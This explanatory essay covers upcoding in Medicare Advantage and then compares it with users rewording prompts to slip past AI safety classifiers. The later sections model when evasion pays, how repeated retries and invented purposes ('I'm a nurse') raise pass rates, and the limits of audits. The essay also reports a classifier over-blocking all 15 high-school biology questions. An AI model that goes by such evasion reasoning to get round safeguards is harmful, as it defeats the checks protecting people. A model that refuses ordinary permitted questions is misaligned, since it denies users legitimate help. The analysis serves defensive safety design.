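Diagnosis counts can also rise without any revision of the codes, when recording more diagnoses brings in more money. Researchers have measured large increases in American hospitals, where one code can move a patient into a better-paid DRG, and among private Medicare insurers, whose income depends on risk scores. MedPAC estimates that these insurers' members score about 10% higher in 2026 than similar people in the rest of Medicare. Many of the additional codes are accurate, so this figure is not a rate of error or fraud.

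### What is one more diagnosis worth?

In traditional Medicare, the government mostly pays for each service, so doctors earn little by recording another diagnosis at an office visit. In Medicare Advantage, the private branch of Medicare, an additional diagnosis can earn the insurer thousands of dollars.

MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) gives the example of an 80-year-old man in 2022. The insurer received $6,726 for his age and sex and $1,284 for his uncomplicated diabetes, a total of $8,010 a year. If it also reported vascular disease, it received another $3,620, which raised the total by 45% to $11,630, however little treatment he needed for the disease.

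CMS sets these amounts from what patients with each recorded condition cost in traditional Medicare. Doctors there have little reason to record mild cases, so the patients whose costs set the $3,620 figure were probably sicker than most people with vascular disease. An insurer that looks for mild cases receives the full amount for each one. MedPAC adds that when doctors in traditional Medicare don't record a disease, the payment model attributes its cost to the conditions they did record, which inflates the amounts for those conditions as well.

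Competition makes it hard for an insurer to record fewer diagnoses than its rivals. In MedPAC's hypothetical example, insurers have identical members, who each cost $900 a month. Medicare sets each insurer's ceiling by multiplying $952, the ceiling for an average member, by its members' risk score. An insurer that bids below its ceiling gets 65% of the difference to spend on extra benefits. Insurer A's members score 0.97, so its ceiling is $923 and it has $15 a month per member to spend. Insurer B records more diagnoses, so its members score 1.03, its ceiling is $981, and it has $52. An insurer that codes like A but earns the top quality rating has only $49, even with its bonus. Insurer B can therefore offer the best benefits without having lower costs or higher quality than the others. HMP Global Learning Network's *Medicare Advantage Overpayments Persist Despite New Efforts* quotes a MedPAC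 commissioner, Scott Sarran, who said the system "creates irresistible incentives to play the game".

### How did hospitals respond to prices?

In *Medicare Upcoding and Hospital Ownership* (2004), Elaine Silverman and Jonathan Skinner tracked the share of Medicare patients with pneumonia and other respiratory infections that hospitals put in the best-paid of several possible DRGs. Between 1989 and 1996, that share rose by 10 percentage points at hospitals that remained non-profit, 23 points at those that remained for-profit, and 37 points at those that converted to for-profit ownership.

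Sicker patients could explain part of a general rise, but it is hard to see why patients would become so much sicker when a hospital changes owners. The new owners might have improved sloppy records as well as exaggerated accurate ones, though, and the shares alone can't separate the two effects.

Leemore Dafny's *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* (2005) has a stronger design because it uses a price change that had nothing to do with patients' health. Many DRGs came in pairs, with a higher price for patients who had a complication or were at least 70. In 1988, Medicare dropped the age rule. This widened the price gap within pairs by varying amounts and changed prices substantially for 43% of Medicare admissions.

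Dafny found that recorded complications increased most where the payment gap widened most, as would be expected if money influences coding. The effect was especially strong at for-profit hospitals. Hospitals had the same financial reason to admit more patients with the diagnoses that now paid more, but there was little sign that they did so or that they treated those patients more intensively.

### Are private insurers' members simply sicker?

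An insurer's members may have high risk scores because the insurer records more diagnoses or because sicker people join it. In *Upcoding*, Geruso and Layton (2015) separated the two explanations by looking at everyone in a county.

Suppose a county has 1,000 people in Medicare with an average score of 1.0, and 100 of them move to private insurers. If the 100 are unusually sick, the average rises among the insurers' members and falls among everyone else, but the county's average stays at 1.0 because it contains the same people. If the insurers' coding adds 6.4% to the scores of 100 average people, the county's average becomes

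(100 × 1.064 + 900 × 1.0) / 1,000 = 1.0064

Only a change in coding, or in people's actual health, can move the county's average.

Enrolment in Medicare Advantage grew quickly after 2006, and much faster in some counties than in others. Geruso and Layton found that when a county's Medicare Advantage share rose by 10 percentage points, its average risk score rose by 0.64 points. That implies members' scores were 6.4% higher than they would have been in traditional Medicare, and 8.7% higher by a member's second year. Because risk scores reflect the previous year's diagnoses, the rise should lag enrolment, and Geruso and Layton used that timing as a further check.

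The method would fail if people's health happened to worsen in the counties where private enrolment grew. But Geruso and Layton calculate that a real change of this size would be equivalent to 39% of people in the market developing diabetes. They also followed people in Massachusetts as they turned 65 and joined Medicare. The gap in scores between those who later chose private insurers and those who chose traditional Medicare was stable before 65 and jumped afterwards.

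Insurers have to persuade doctors to write the codes. Where the doctors' own organisation owned the insurer, risk scores were 16% higher than in traditional Medicare, nearly three times the effect for insurers without such ties. Research that MedPAC cites suggests a similar pattern in primary care practices that belong to large companies. Two years after a doctor joined one, the risk scores of the doctor's Medicare Advantage patients had risen by 25%, while their use of care and the scores implied by their prescriptions had not.

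Geruso and Layton use "upcoding" for everything from tests that patients value to fraud, so their figure of 6% to 16% measures coding intensity, not the share of codes that are false.

### How large is the effect in 2026?

MedPAC compares the average risk score in Medicare Advantage with that of people in traditional Medicare who are similar in age, sex, eligibility for Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) and whether they live in an institution. It attributes any remaining difference to coding. For 2026, excluding patients with kidney failure, it projects that Medicare Advantage scores will be 10.3% higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare.

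By law, CMS must cut every Medicare Advantage risk score by at least 5.9% to make up for this. What remains is

1.103 × (1 − 0.059) = 1.038

or about 4%, which MedPAC expects to cost $22 billion in 2026. To remove the whole difference, the cut would have to be

1 − 1 / 1.103 = 9.3%

CMS has the power to set a larger cut than the minimum but never has.

MedPAC estimates that Medicare Advantage costs $76 billion more than traditional Medicare would for the same people. Coding accounts for less than a third of that amount. Favourable selection, in which people who cost less than their risk scores predict are more likely to join, adds $57 billion. The two effects total slightly more than $76 billion because, by MedPAC's estimate, Medicare Advantage would cost about $3 billion less than traditional Medicare without them.

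Insurers differ widely around the average. In 2024, the ten largest ranged from 8% below traditional Medicare to 20% above it, and among insurers of all sizes, eight were more than 20% above. *Insurer-Level Estimates of Revenue From Differential Coding in Medicare Advantage* (2025) covers 697 contracts from 193 insurers. According to AJMC's (2025) summary of the results, coding differences brought insurers an extra $33 billion in 2021, and UnitedHealth Group received 42% of it. UnitedHealth had 27% of the members that year.

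These differences make the flat cut unfair. After the cut, the lowest-scoring of the ten largest insurers is 13% below comparable people in traditional Medicare (0.92 × 0.941 = 0.87), while the highest-scoring is still 13% above (1.20 × 0.941 = 1.13). A cut of 9.3% would put them at 17% below and 9% above. That larger cut would recover the right total but take much of it from insurers that never inflated their scores.

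A flat cut also barely weakens the incentive to look for diagnoses, since it would only reduce the $3,620 payment for vascular disease to $3,406. MedPAC would prefer to exclude the sources of diagnoses that insurers exploit most, and then perhaps group insurers into three tiers, with larger cuts for those that code more heavily.

### The dispute over the estimate

Officials at CMS have published a much lower figure. In *An updated analysis of coding pattern differences in Medicare advantage* (2026), Albanese, Aramanda and colleagues calculated what 2022 risk scores would have been under V28, the payment model that CMS phased in between 2024 and 2026. They found that an effect of 1.5 to 2.0 percentage points remained after the 5.9% cut. MedPAC's estimate for 2022, under the model in force that year, is about 10%.

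Adler, Feyman and Ippolito (2026), in *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage*, point out that this calculation assumes insurers don't react to the new model. It uses diagnoses from a year when insurers were still trying to maximise their scores under the old one. Once the new model pays for different conditions, insurers will look for those instead, so the estimate probably overstates how much V28 saves.

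*Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, argues that the official estimate is compatible with MedPAC's 4%, because the official figure is for 2022, MedPAC's is for 2026, and coding intensity tends to grow. The arithmetic supports this. MedPAC measured growth of 0.7 points between 2023 and 2024. Four years at that rate would add 2.8 points, or about 2.6 after the cut, which would raise the official estimate from 1.5–2.0% to 4.1–4.6%. The two sides therefore mostly agree about V28.

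MedPAC's projections are still uncertain. In March 2025, it expected coding intensity of 16.4% for that year, and a year later it lowered the figure to 12.5%. Actual scores under V28 accounted for 1.8 points of the revision, slower growth for another 1.8, and a technical change for 0.3. The total revision of 3.9 points was as large as the net effect that MedPAC now projects for 2026.

AHIP, the insurers' trade association, had rejected the earlier figure. Its *CMS Effectively Rebuts MedPAC Estimates on Coding Intensity in Medicare* (2025) argues that CMS refuted MedPAC by keeping the cut at 5.9%, the legal minimum. But CMS has chosen the minimum every year since 2014, while MedPAC's estimates ranged widely, so the choice by itself is weak evidence about how much insurers code.

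A better objection is that MedPAC's method counts any real difference in health as coding. If Medicare Advantage members are sicker than other people of the same age, sex and income group, the estimate is too high, and if they are healthier, it is too low. MedPAC tested additional characteristics and found they made little difference. Several studies using other methods produced slightly higher estimates than MedPAC's, including one that accounted for differences in mortality and found 8.4% for 2014.

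MedPAC also checks its combined estimate for coding and selection against insurers' bids. If coding and selection had no effect, the bids would imply that insurers provide care for 28% less than traditional Medicare. The recent studies MedPAC reviewed found savings of 12% to 16%, although two of the three used small, unrepresentative samples.

The estimates are still disputed. Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *MedPAC chair defends Medicare Advantage overpayment analysis at insurer lobby event*, reports that MedPAC's chair, Amol Navathe, defended them in front of the industry in September. The Congressional Budget Office projects a lower total, with the government paying 5% to 10% more for Medicare Advantage, compared with MedPAC's 14%, according to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO Analysis Suggests $1 Trillion in Medicare Advantage Overpayments* (2026). That range covers selection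 as well as coding, so it doesn't show how much insurers' coding adds.

### Why isn't all of this fraud?

KFF describes a 73-year-old man with diabetes and heart failure, for whom Medicare pays an insurer $10,943 in 2026. The insurer reviews his chart and finds that he also meets the definition of morbid obesity, which raises the payment by 18%, to $12,911. The code is correct, but a doctor in traditional Medicare might never have recorded it, so Medicare pays more for him than the model's designers intended.

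Accurate codes can therefore add to coding intensity, and false codes can leave it unchanged if doctors in traditional Medicare record the same false diagnoses equally often. MedPAC says nobody knows how much unsupported codes and coding intensity overlap.

Laboratory results help show how much of the difference is real illness. MedPAC cites a 2025 study by Oseran and colleagues, who used medical records and laboratory data to work out how common several conditions actually were. After adjustment for age and sex, obesity, high blood pressure, high cholesterol and chronic kidney disease were no more common in Medicare Advantage than in traditional Medicare. But another study found that obesity appeared 96% more often in insurers' payment data than in traditional Medicare's data, and moderate (stage 3) kidney disease appeared 56% more often.

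Those differences must come mostly from how diagnoses are recorded. They don't show which group's records are wrong, because traditional Medicare could be missing many real cases, and the audits of hospital codes found that omissions are common. Which group is wrong hardly matters for payment, because the model relies on both groups having the same recording habits, and their habits differ.

Diabetes was an exception, since the laboratory data showed that it is more common in Medicare Advantage. Some of what MedPAC attributes to coding may therefore be illness. But insurers may still have overstated how severe the diabetes was. They reported complicated diabetes, which brought higher payments, far more often than traditional Medicare did, and uncomplicated diabetes less often. The contracts with the highest coding intensity reported acute complications twice as often as traditional Medicare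 did for similar people.

Another check uses a source that doesn't affect the insurer's payment. *Excess Diagnosis Coding In Medicare Advantage* compares the diagnoses on hospital claims with assessments that nursing facility clinicians made at about the same time. These clinicians assess patients from both branches of Medicare. MedPAC reports that this comparison also showed higher coding intensity in Medicare Advantage.

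Medical records also show whether anyone treated a diagnosed condition. Insurers conduct chart reviews, in which staff search old medical records for diagnoses that doctors didn't report. They also arrange health risk assessments, often at a yearly check-up or in the member's home. In 2022, chart reviews identified 33.2 million conditions that affect payment. For 9.0 million of them, MedPAC found no other record that year of a visit to a doctor or hospital for the condition. The same was true of 5.7 million of the 17.1 million conditions from health risk assessments. Diagnoses found only through chart reviews or health risk assessments brought insurers about $34 billion in 2023, and MedPAC attributes about half of all coding intensity to them.

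Someone with heart failure would normally see a doctor about it at least once a year. If there is no such visit, the diagnosis may be wrong or out of date, which makes the code false, or the code may be correct and the patient may be going without care. Neither is a good reason to pay the insurer more.

### What did V28 change?

CMS designed V28 to pay less for the conditions that insurers recorded much more often than traditional Medicare did. According to Adler and colleagues, it removed about 2,000 codes from the payment formula. Angina no longer raises payments, for example, and fewer kinds of vascular disease do, so the code in MedPAC's example might now add nothing. CMS still collects the diagnoses it no longer pays for.

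For diabetes, CMS instead equalized payments across grades of severity. The previous model, V24, paid more for diabetes with complications than without. V28 pays the same whether complications are acute, chronic or absent, so insurers still gain by reporting diabetes but gain nothing by reporting a more severe grade. However, they now receive too little for severe diabetics compared with mild ones. This gives them some reason to avoid severe diabetics, which Medicare's risk adjustment is meant to prevent.

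The early results are good. In *Medicare Advantage coding intensity during the first year*, MedPAC analyst Johnson (2026) compared each insurer's 2024 scores under both models. Medicare Advantage enrollees scored 18% higher than similar people in traditional Medicare under V24 and 9% higher under V28. Only a third of the 2024 payment depended on V28, but Johnson estimates that payments would have been $10 billion higher without it.

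The reduction was also better targeted than a flat cut.

| Insurer's coding intensity under V24 | Share of enrolment | Average change under V28, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% below traditional Medicare | 0.2% | +0.3 |
| 0 to 10% below | 4.8% | −1.6 |
| 0 to 5% above | 9.1% | −7.9 |
| 5 to 10% above | 4.2% | −5.0 |
| 10 to 15% above | 19.3% | −5.5 |
| 15 to 20% above | 30.8% | −8.5 |
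| 20 to 25% above | 20.0% | −11.5 |
| More than 25% above | 1.5% | −23.3 |

The exception is the group just above traditional Medicare, which lost more than some heavier coders. Three insurers with nearly identical coding intensity under V24, between 14.5% and 14.9%, had 8.6%, 0.5% and 11.8% under V28. They had presumably reached similar totals with different diagnoses, only some of which V28 removed.

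Much of the difference in coding between the two branches of Medicare remains. Johnson looked at the ten conditions that contributed most to the gap under V24 and found that the codes V28 excludes made up 30% of it. The other 70% comes from codes that still count, mainly for diabetes, heart failure, chronic lung disease and morbid obesity, and 29 of those codes account for 52% of the gap. CMS can't just drop them, because the diseases are common, serious and expensive, and an insurer that covers many people with heart failure needs the payments.

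Insurers had warned that lower payments would hurt their members. According to an analysis cited by KFF, insurers passed on 17% to 24% of the expected reduction in the first two years, through lower benefits or higher charges. Arnold Ventures says in its *Comment Letter on 2027 MA Advance Notice* (2026) that insurers absorbed over three-quarters of it. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that campaigns for lower payments, also helps to fund KFF's work, and the two figures may come from the same analysis. MedPAC's data are consistent with these figures, as the money available for extra benefits reached a record in 2026.

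### Why have audits recovered so little?

CMS also checks whether the medical record supports the codes an insurer submitted, and the insurer has to repay money for unsupported codes. For payments up to 2017, CMS audited about 5% of contracts a year and sampled 201 members from each.

In most of the contracts that CMS audited for 2007, unsupported codes had raised payments by well over 10%. Of 90 audits covering 2011 to 2013, 71 found net overpayments, and in 23 of those the overpayments came to $1,000 or more per member.

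But CMS recovered money only for the people in the sample. For 2007, it recovered $13.7 million from 37 contracts, an average of about $370,000 per contract and $1,842 per sampled member. At that rate for every member, an insurer would owe $92 million on a contract with 50,000 people. An insurer with a 1-in-20 chance of an audit in any year, and about $370,000 to repay if audited, had little financial reason to check its codes.

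In 2023, CMS issued a rule that let it extrapolate from the sample to other members, beginning with payments for 2018. The rule also withdrew an offset that CMS had promised in 2012 for errors in traditional Medicare's own records, and Humana, one of the largest insurers, sued over the withdrawal. Suppose a disease costs $4,000 a year to treat, but a quarter of the patients with that code in traditional Medicare don't have it. The average extra cost per coded patient is then $3,000, which becomes the payment. An insurer that has to repay the money for every unsupported code would receive only $3,000 for each patient who has the disease and costs $4,000 to treat.

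The insurers' argument is sound in principle, although diseases that doctors in traditional Medicare fail to record push payments in the opposite direction. A federal court in Texas struck down the rule in September 2025 without deciding which effect is larger. It did so because CMS had changed its reasons for the rule between the proposal and the final version without giving insurers a proper chance to respond. CMS has appealed, and as of March 2026 it was unclear how much it could recover.

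CMS had announced in May 2025 that it would audit all contracts, using more coders, larger samples and "enhanced technology". It selected 355 contracts for 2019, up from 58 for 2018. *Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage* proposes ranking contracts by coding intensity to decide which to examine first. That would direct auditors to the contracts with the most intensive coding, which may not be those with the most false codes. An insurer that thoroughly documents real diseases could rank high and still pass its audit.

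### The 2027 rule on chart reviews

For 2027 payments, CMS will stop counting diagnoses from "unlinked" chart reviews, which the insurer has not connected to a particular visit with a doctor or hospital. CMS made the decision on April 6, 2026, with an exception for people who switch insurers, according to Cozeva's *CMS 2027 Final Notice*. CMS expects the rule to lower average payments by about 1.5%. Correa and Patil's *The Game(ing) isn't Over* puts the saving at $7.12 billion.

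The rule does not affect most chart reviews. In KFF's analysis of 2022 data, only a third of the diagnoses that insurers added through chart reviews were unlinked. Vascular disease was among the most common of these, and Medicare had already stopped paying for much of it under V28. KFF also expects insurers could work harder to link reviews to visits, so that the same diagnoses count again.

Brookings' *Comments on the 2027 Medicare Part C and D Advance Notice* makes a similar point about insurers recapturing the excluded diagnoses, and concludes that the 5.9% cut is probably too small even if they don't. Under the rules CMS first proposed, the coding gap would fall by 2.4 points in 2027, less than the roughly 4 points MedPAC estimates for 2026.

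CMS also put off its plan to recalculate the payment model using diagnoses from 2023 and spending from 2024, in place of data about five years older. The delay has no end date and is the main reason CMS now expects payments to rise by 2.48% instead of 0.09%. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Will See Higher Payments* describes a large lobbying campaign by the industry for higher rates. Fierce Healthcare's *CMS gives Medicare Advantage rates a 2.48% bump for 2027 plan year* quotes CMS official Chris Klomp, who co-wrote the lower estimate of coding intensity, as saying the delay would give the V28 changes time to "settle".

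### How are insurers adapting?

Insurers have recovered from earlier cuts. MedPAC estimates that a new payment model, which CMS phased in between 2014 and 2016, reduced coding intensity by about 2.5 points. The flat cut reached 5.9% in 2018. In 2018 and 2019, coding still added about 4% to payments after that cut, and by 2022 it added 10%. Correa and Patil attribute the rise to better technology and more effective coding practices, and expect insurers to respond similarly to V28.

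It is too early to tell whether they are right. The good results for 2024 come from diagnoses that doctors recorded in 2023, before Medicare had paid anyone under V28, so they mainly show how the new formula affects payment for old coding habits. MedPAC found that growth under V24 slowed from about 1.6 points a year between 2019 and 2023 to 0.7 between 2023 and 2024, but one year is weak evidence of a trend, and the pandemic had distorted the years before it.

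Correa and Patil say that since V28 arrived, vendors have offered training programmes, coding manuals and specialised AI tools for the new model. One vendor, ASP RCM Solutions, advises clients to connect laboratory results to codes for the stage of a patient's kidney disease, to "capture the offsets you are now entitled to". If the laboratory results are right, those codes will be accurate, and an auditor would have no reason to reject them.

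Insurers were using AI before V28. MedPAC cites 2020 material in which companies describe software that selects the charts most likely to produce revenue, and KFF mentions AI tools in chart reviews. Neither reports how many codes these tools add, nor do Correa and Patil, so the effect of AI on coding intensity is unknown.

A tool of this kind could raise payments without adding any false codes. Suppose the records of 1,000 members are missing 50 accurate codes and contain 50 false ones. Correcting both kinds of error would leave the total unchanged, but a reviewer who looks only for missing codes would add 50 accurate ones and leave the 50 false ones in place. Several lawsuits allege that insurers used chart reviews this way. Software that reads every chart makes it cheaper to search for missing codes. It could also make it cheaper to search for false ones, but the insurer earns money only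 from finding missing codes.

MedPAC expects to have a second year of V28 scores for its next annual report. Those scores will reflect diagnoses from 2024, the first year insurers recorded diagnoses while Medicare was paying under the new model.

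## Do people who write requests behave like hospitals that upcode?

Hospitals and insurers look for codes that pay more. A person whose request a chatbot has blocked has a similar reason to reword it until it is sorted into a category with a milder rule. In both cases, the response depends on how much there is to gain from the better category and how hard it is to reach. But insurers are few, known by name and open to audit, while a chatbot user can try again within seconds and usually leaves no record of what they wanted. The clinical research is therefore a good guide to where people will put pressure on request classifiers, but not to how much.

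### When is it worth changing the text?

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes classification as a game between two players. Jury publishes a classifier, and Contestant studies it and may change an input before Jury classifies it. Jury wants verdicts that are right about the original input, while Contestant wants a good verdict without spending much money or effort on changes. In the opening example, a school selects pupils by the number of books at home because that number predicts success at school. Once parents know this, they can fill an attic with books nobody reads, and the number stops predicting success.

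Let x be the original input, y the cheapest input that Jury would accept, and c(x, y) the cost of turning one into the other. Hardt and colleagues count acceptance as 1 and rejection as −1, so Contestant makes the change when

c(x, y) < 2

or, in general, when the cost is less than the gain. Insurers follow the same rule. In MedPAC's example, a diagnosis of vascular disease was worth $3,620 a year. If it cost $100 to search a member's chart (a made-up figure), the search would pay as long as more than 1 chart in 36 contained such a diagnosis.

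Rewriting a request takes time and can make it less useful to the person who sends it. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, where the loss of usefulness is easy to see. A spammer whose message links to malware can't remove the link without defeating the purpose of the message. Some parts of a request are also easier to change than others. Anyone can add "I'm a nurse", whether or not it is true, but someone who needs to know a dangerous dose has to ask for it in some form. A classifier that relies on the stated purpose is using the part of the request that is easiest to fake.

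### Why a threshold can fail once people know about it

Suppose a classifier gives every request a danger score from 0 to 100 and blocks those that score 50 or more. When people write without thinking about the classifier, harmless requests are spread evenly between 0 and 50 and harmful ones between 50 and 100, so the classifier makes no mistakes.

Then people learn how the classifier works. An answer is worth 10 units more to them than a block, and each point they take off the score loses them 0.5 units through extra effort and missing detail. It is worth taking off up to 20 points, because 20 × 0.5 = 10. Harmful requests that would have scored between 50 and 70 now get through. These make up 40% of all harmful requests, so sensitivity falls from 100% to 60%, even though the classifier and what people want haven't changed.

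The developer could lower the threshold to 30. Nobody would then disguise a harmful request, because lowering its score by the necessary 20 points or more would take at least as much effort as the answer is worth. But 40% of harmless requests score between 30 and 50. If the people who write them know what to change, they can get an answer with an average of 5 units of effort. If they don't, the classifier blocks their requests. Anthropic's safety margin has the same effect as this lower threshold, and honest users have to make extra effort or go without answers.

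The lower threshold works only because rewording is equally hard for everyone. If practised attackers could lower their score by a point with 0.2 units of effort, they would be willing to lower it by up to 50 points, and the developer would have to block every request to stop them all.

Hardt and colleagues show that a developer can feasibly calculate the best classifier, allowing for how people will respond to it, when the effort or expense of responding has a simple form. With books, for example, moving from 50 to 100 costs the price of the extra 50. On the spam data, their method beat a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming. For effort or expense in general, they prove that no efficient method can reliably come close to the best classifier, assuming the computer science conjecture that P differs from NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*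 (2026) proves a similar result, under a related assumption, for the easier goal of finding a classifier that no small adjustment would improve. These two limits are worst-case results, so a classifier could still do well in practice. A bigger obstacle may be that developers don't know how much effort it takes people to reword their requests.

### How do requesters differ from insurers?

| | Private Medicare insurers | People who write requests |
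|---|---|---|
| Label they want | A diagnosis that pays more | A category with fewer restrictions |
| Who writes the text | Mostly doctors, who also use it for treatment | The requester, for the chatbot alone |
| Cost of another attempt | A chart search or a home visit | Usually a few seconds of typing |
| Identity | Known companies with contracts | Often unknown |
| Independent evidence | Charts, laboratory results, prescriptions | Usually none |
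| If caught | May have to repay money | May lose access, but keep the answer |

An insurer has to add information to get a better label, and an auditor can look for evidence that the information is true. A requester can often get a better label by leaving information out, and the person checking the request can't see what is missing.

People can also reword a request and retry it with little effort. Anthropic tells people whose conversation has switched to a weaker model that editing the message before retrying "often helps". That is reasonable advice for someone the classifier has misunderstood, but it works just as well for someone it has understood correctly. If each new version had a 10% chance of passing, independently of the others, 20 versions would give an 88% chance that at least one passed. Real attempts resemble each other, so the true figure would be lower, but an insurer can't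 submit the same patient 20 times to see which version pays. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) points out that models become less reliable when people reword requests to conceal harmful intent.

However, far fewer requesters than insurers have a reason to try. Almost any insurer earns more by recording another diagnosis that counts towards payment. Most chatbot users gain nothing by rewording their requests, because nobody has blocked them. Harmful requests are so rare that most people who do get blocked are harmless, so most rewording is probably honest.

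Honest rewording can make the label more accurate. If a nurse first asks only "How much warfarin is too much?" and then adds that the question concerns a patient on a medical ward, the second message describes the situation better. Similarly, many of the additional codes in Medicare Advantage record real diseases, so coding intensity doesn't measure fraud. For the same reason, a developer can't conclude that people are lying because they often edit blocked messages.

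### Which clinical findings apply to requests?

The finding most likely to apply to people who write requests is that the pressure to upcode is strongest where a definition is loose and the consequences differ sharply between categories. When Medicare changed its prices in 1988, recorded complications rose most where the payment gap had widened most. Insurers later reported complicated diabetes, which paid more, far more often than traditional Medicare did. Both conditions are necessary, because a hospital gains nothing by stretching a definition that doesn't affect payment, and it can hardly record a broken leg as heart failure, however much that would pay.

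In Anthropic's cybersecurity policy for Fable 5, the boundary between high-risk and low-risk dual use meets both conditions. Finding a flaw and showing that it can be exploited are often steps in the same job, so a small change of wording can move a request across the boundary. Which side it falls on may determine whether a much stronger model answers it. Ransomware and routine debugging are too far apart for one new sentence to turn one into the other. A developer with limited time for reviewing decisions should use it on boundaries like the one between high-risk and low-risk dual use.

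The percentages don't apply to chatbots. The 10% gap in Medicare Advantage risk scores resulted from particular prices, recording habits and a payment cut that never matched the problem, none of which has a counterpart in a chatbot. We can't say whether the figure for chatbots should be higher or lower, because retrying a request is easier than upcoding but fewer people want to do it.

A developer could copy the design of the 1988 study to measure how much its own users respond to a rule. It could soften the rule for one category, leave a similar category alone, and compare the share of blocked messages that people edit and resend in each. If that share fell from 30% to 18% in the first category and stayed at 30% in the second, the difference of 12 percentage points would be an estimate of the response.

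### Would smaller differences in treatment help?

In the danger-score example, a blocked user lost 10 units. If the developer instead sent flagged requests to a weaker model whose answer was worth only 5 units less, users would reword their requests to lower the score by at most 10 points. Only 20% of harmful requests would then get past the classifier, compared with 40% under blocking. Anthropic's fallback models reduce the gain from rewording in this way. Medicare also reduced the gain from upcoding when V28 set the same payment for every grade of diabetes.

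Equal payments for diabetes now give insurers too little for severe diabetics, and similarly, a professional with a demanding and legitimate question may get an answer that isn't good enough. Harmful requests that the classifier catches get a weaker answer instead of none, which is tolerable if the weaker model can't do much damage. The method therefore suits vague boundaries where mistakes in either direction do little harm, but it would be a bad way to handle requests for biological weapons.

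A developer could also hide the difference, since people can't respond to a rule they don't know about. Fable 5's developer at first did this with some requests about building AI, but Fortune (2026) reports that a backlash began within hours of the launch. Hardt and colleagues call secrecy a weak defence because information leaks and outsiders can often work out the rules from the verdicts.

### Judging the answer instead of the purpose

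OpenAI introduced a more thorough change with GPT-5 in August 2025. Yuan and colleagues had asked o3, an earlier model trained to refuse harmful requests, for the same technical figures about igniting a firework material in two different wordings. It answered one in full and refused the other, because its training had taught it to judge what the user seemed to intend and the two wordings suggested different intentions.

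Their alternative, safe-completion training, judges the reply. In the first stage, the model learns from sample replies of three kinds. It should answer harmless questions fully, give general guidance without operational detail when the content is restricted, and otherwise decline with a short reason and some alternatives. In the second stage, the model writes its own replies and other models score each one for safety (s) and helpfulness (h), both from 0 to 1. The reward is

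r = h × s

An explanation or a useful alternative can also count as helpful. The table uses made-up scores to show how the formula might rank four replies to a risky question.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detailed but borderline | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| General overview, with advice on training | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

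OpenAI rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour to match. The policy used to depend on whether a prompt sought advice on wrongdoing, and now depends on whether the reply would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, a user can now get a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not instructions.

This should weaken the incentive to invent a purpose, because a better excuse doesn't make the same reply any safer. People who want to do harm still gain by hiding their intent, because if they state it clearly, the model should refuse them even general information that it would give to others. The policy is meant to limit their gain to that general information.

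Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four replies to each. GPT-5's rate of safe replies was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on dual-use prompts, where the intent was unclear, and 10 points higher on malicious ones. The two models differ in many other ways, so the team also trained a pair of smaller models that differed only in their safety training. Safe-completion training made the smaller model's replies more helpful, and safer on dual-use prompts. Safety on other prompts stayed about the same, apart from a small decline on malicious prompts about illicit acts.

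The remaining mistakes were less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. People who had not seen OpenAI's policy also compared replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, compared with 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model's in 30%.

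These are good results, but OpenAI collected the prompts from ordinary traffic, written by people who were not responding to the new training. The test therefore resembles the threshold example before anyone had learned how the classifier worked. It shows that the method handles unclear intent better, but not how much of that advantage would remain after users adapted.

The main objection to judging only the reply is that it ignores context even when that context is true. A licensed pyrotechnician who asks GPT-5 for those figures gets safety standards to consult and an offer to draft a checklist for suppliers. Similarly, the nurse can be told a dangerous dose of warfarin only if anyone can. Judging the reply also still leaves a vague boundary, now between an overview and usable instructions, although a mistake there may only deprive the user of some detail.

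*ALTSTEER* (2026) makes a smaller change. It keeps the boundary between answering and refusing, and makes the refusals more constructive. This is kinder to users whose requests are refused, but leaves them with more to gain from getting an answer instead.

### Can developers review accounts or audit samples?

We can learn little about a writer from a single message, but perhaps more from a month of them. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists "a range of account trust signals" among the things the company uses to refine its safeguards for Opus 5. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), the consequences of a suspected violation can range from a warning or slower service to the loss of the account.

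False flags cluster in certain subjects. In the exam-question test, Fable 5's classifiers blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, so a biology teacher could get five flags in an afternoon. If a classifier instead flagged 1% of harmless requests at random, a harmless user would have about a 1 in 730,000 chance of getting five or more flags in 20 requests. Because of this clustering, account reviewers need information other than the number of flags, or they will mostly find people who work in sensitive fields.

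It also works badly against people with many accounts. Anthropic says distillation campaigns often use thousands of fake accounts. Each may look ordinary by itself. Medicare doesn't face this problem, because an insurer can't split itself into thousands of unknown companies.

Sampled audits depend on identity even more. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, add audits to the model of Hardt and colleagues. In their example, a loan applicant can fake a report of assets at a cost of 0.2 or earn a credential for 0.6. Acceptance is worth 1, and someone who is caught loses that and pays a penalty of 1. If p is the chance of detection, faking costs

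0.2 + 2p

in expectation. At p = 5%, this is 0.3, so the applicant fakes the report. At 40% it is 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential. The change comes at 20%.

Unlike a hospital, a chatbot user with a harmful purpose has no honest route to what they want, so their alternative is to give up, which is worth 0. The same formula then gives a required detection rate of 40%. If the audit comes after the chatbot has answered, the person keeps the answer, whereas an insurer can recover money it paid for an unsupported code. The person then loses only the penalty of 1, which raises the required rate to 80%. If the penalty is a closed account that they can replace for free, no detection rate is high enough to deter them.

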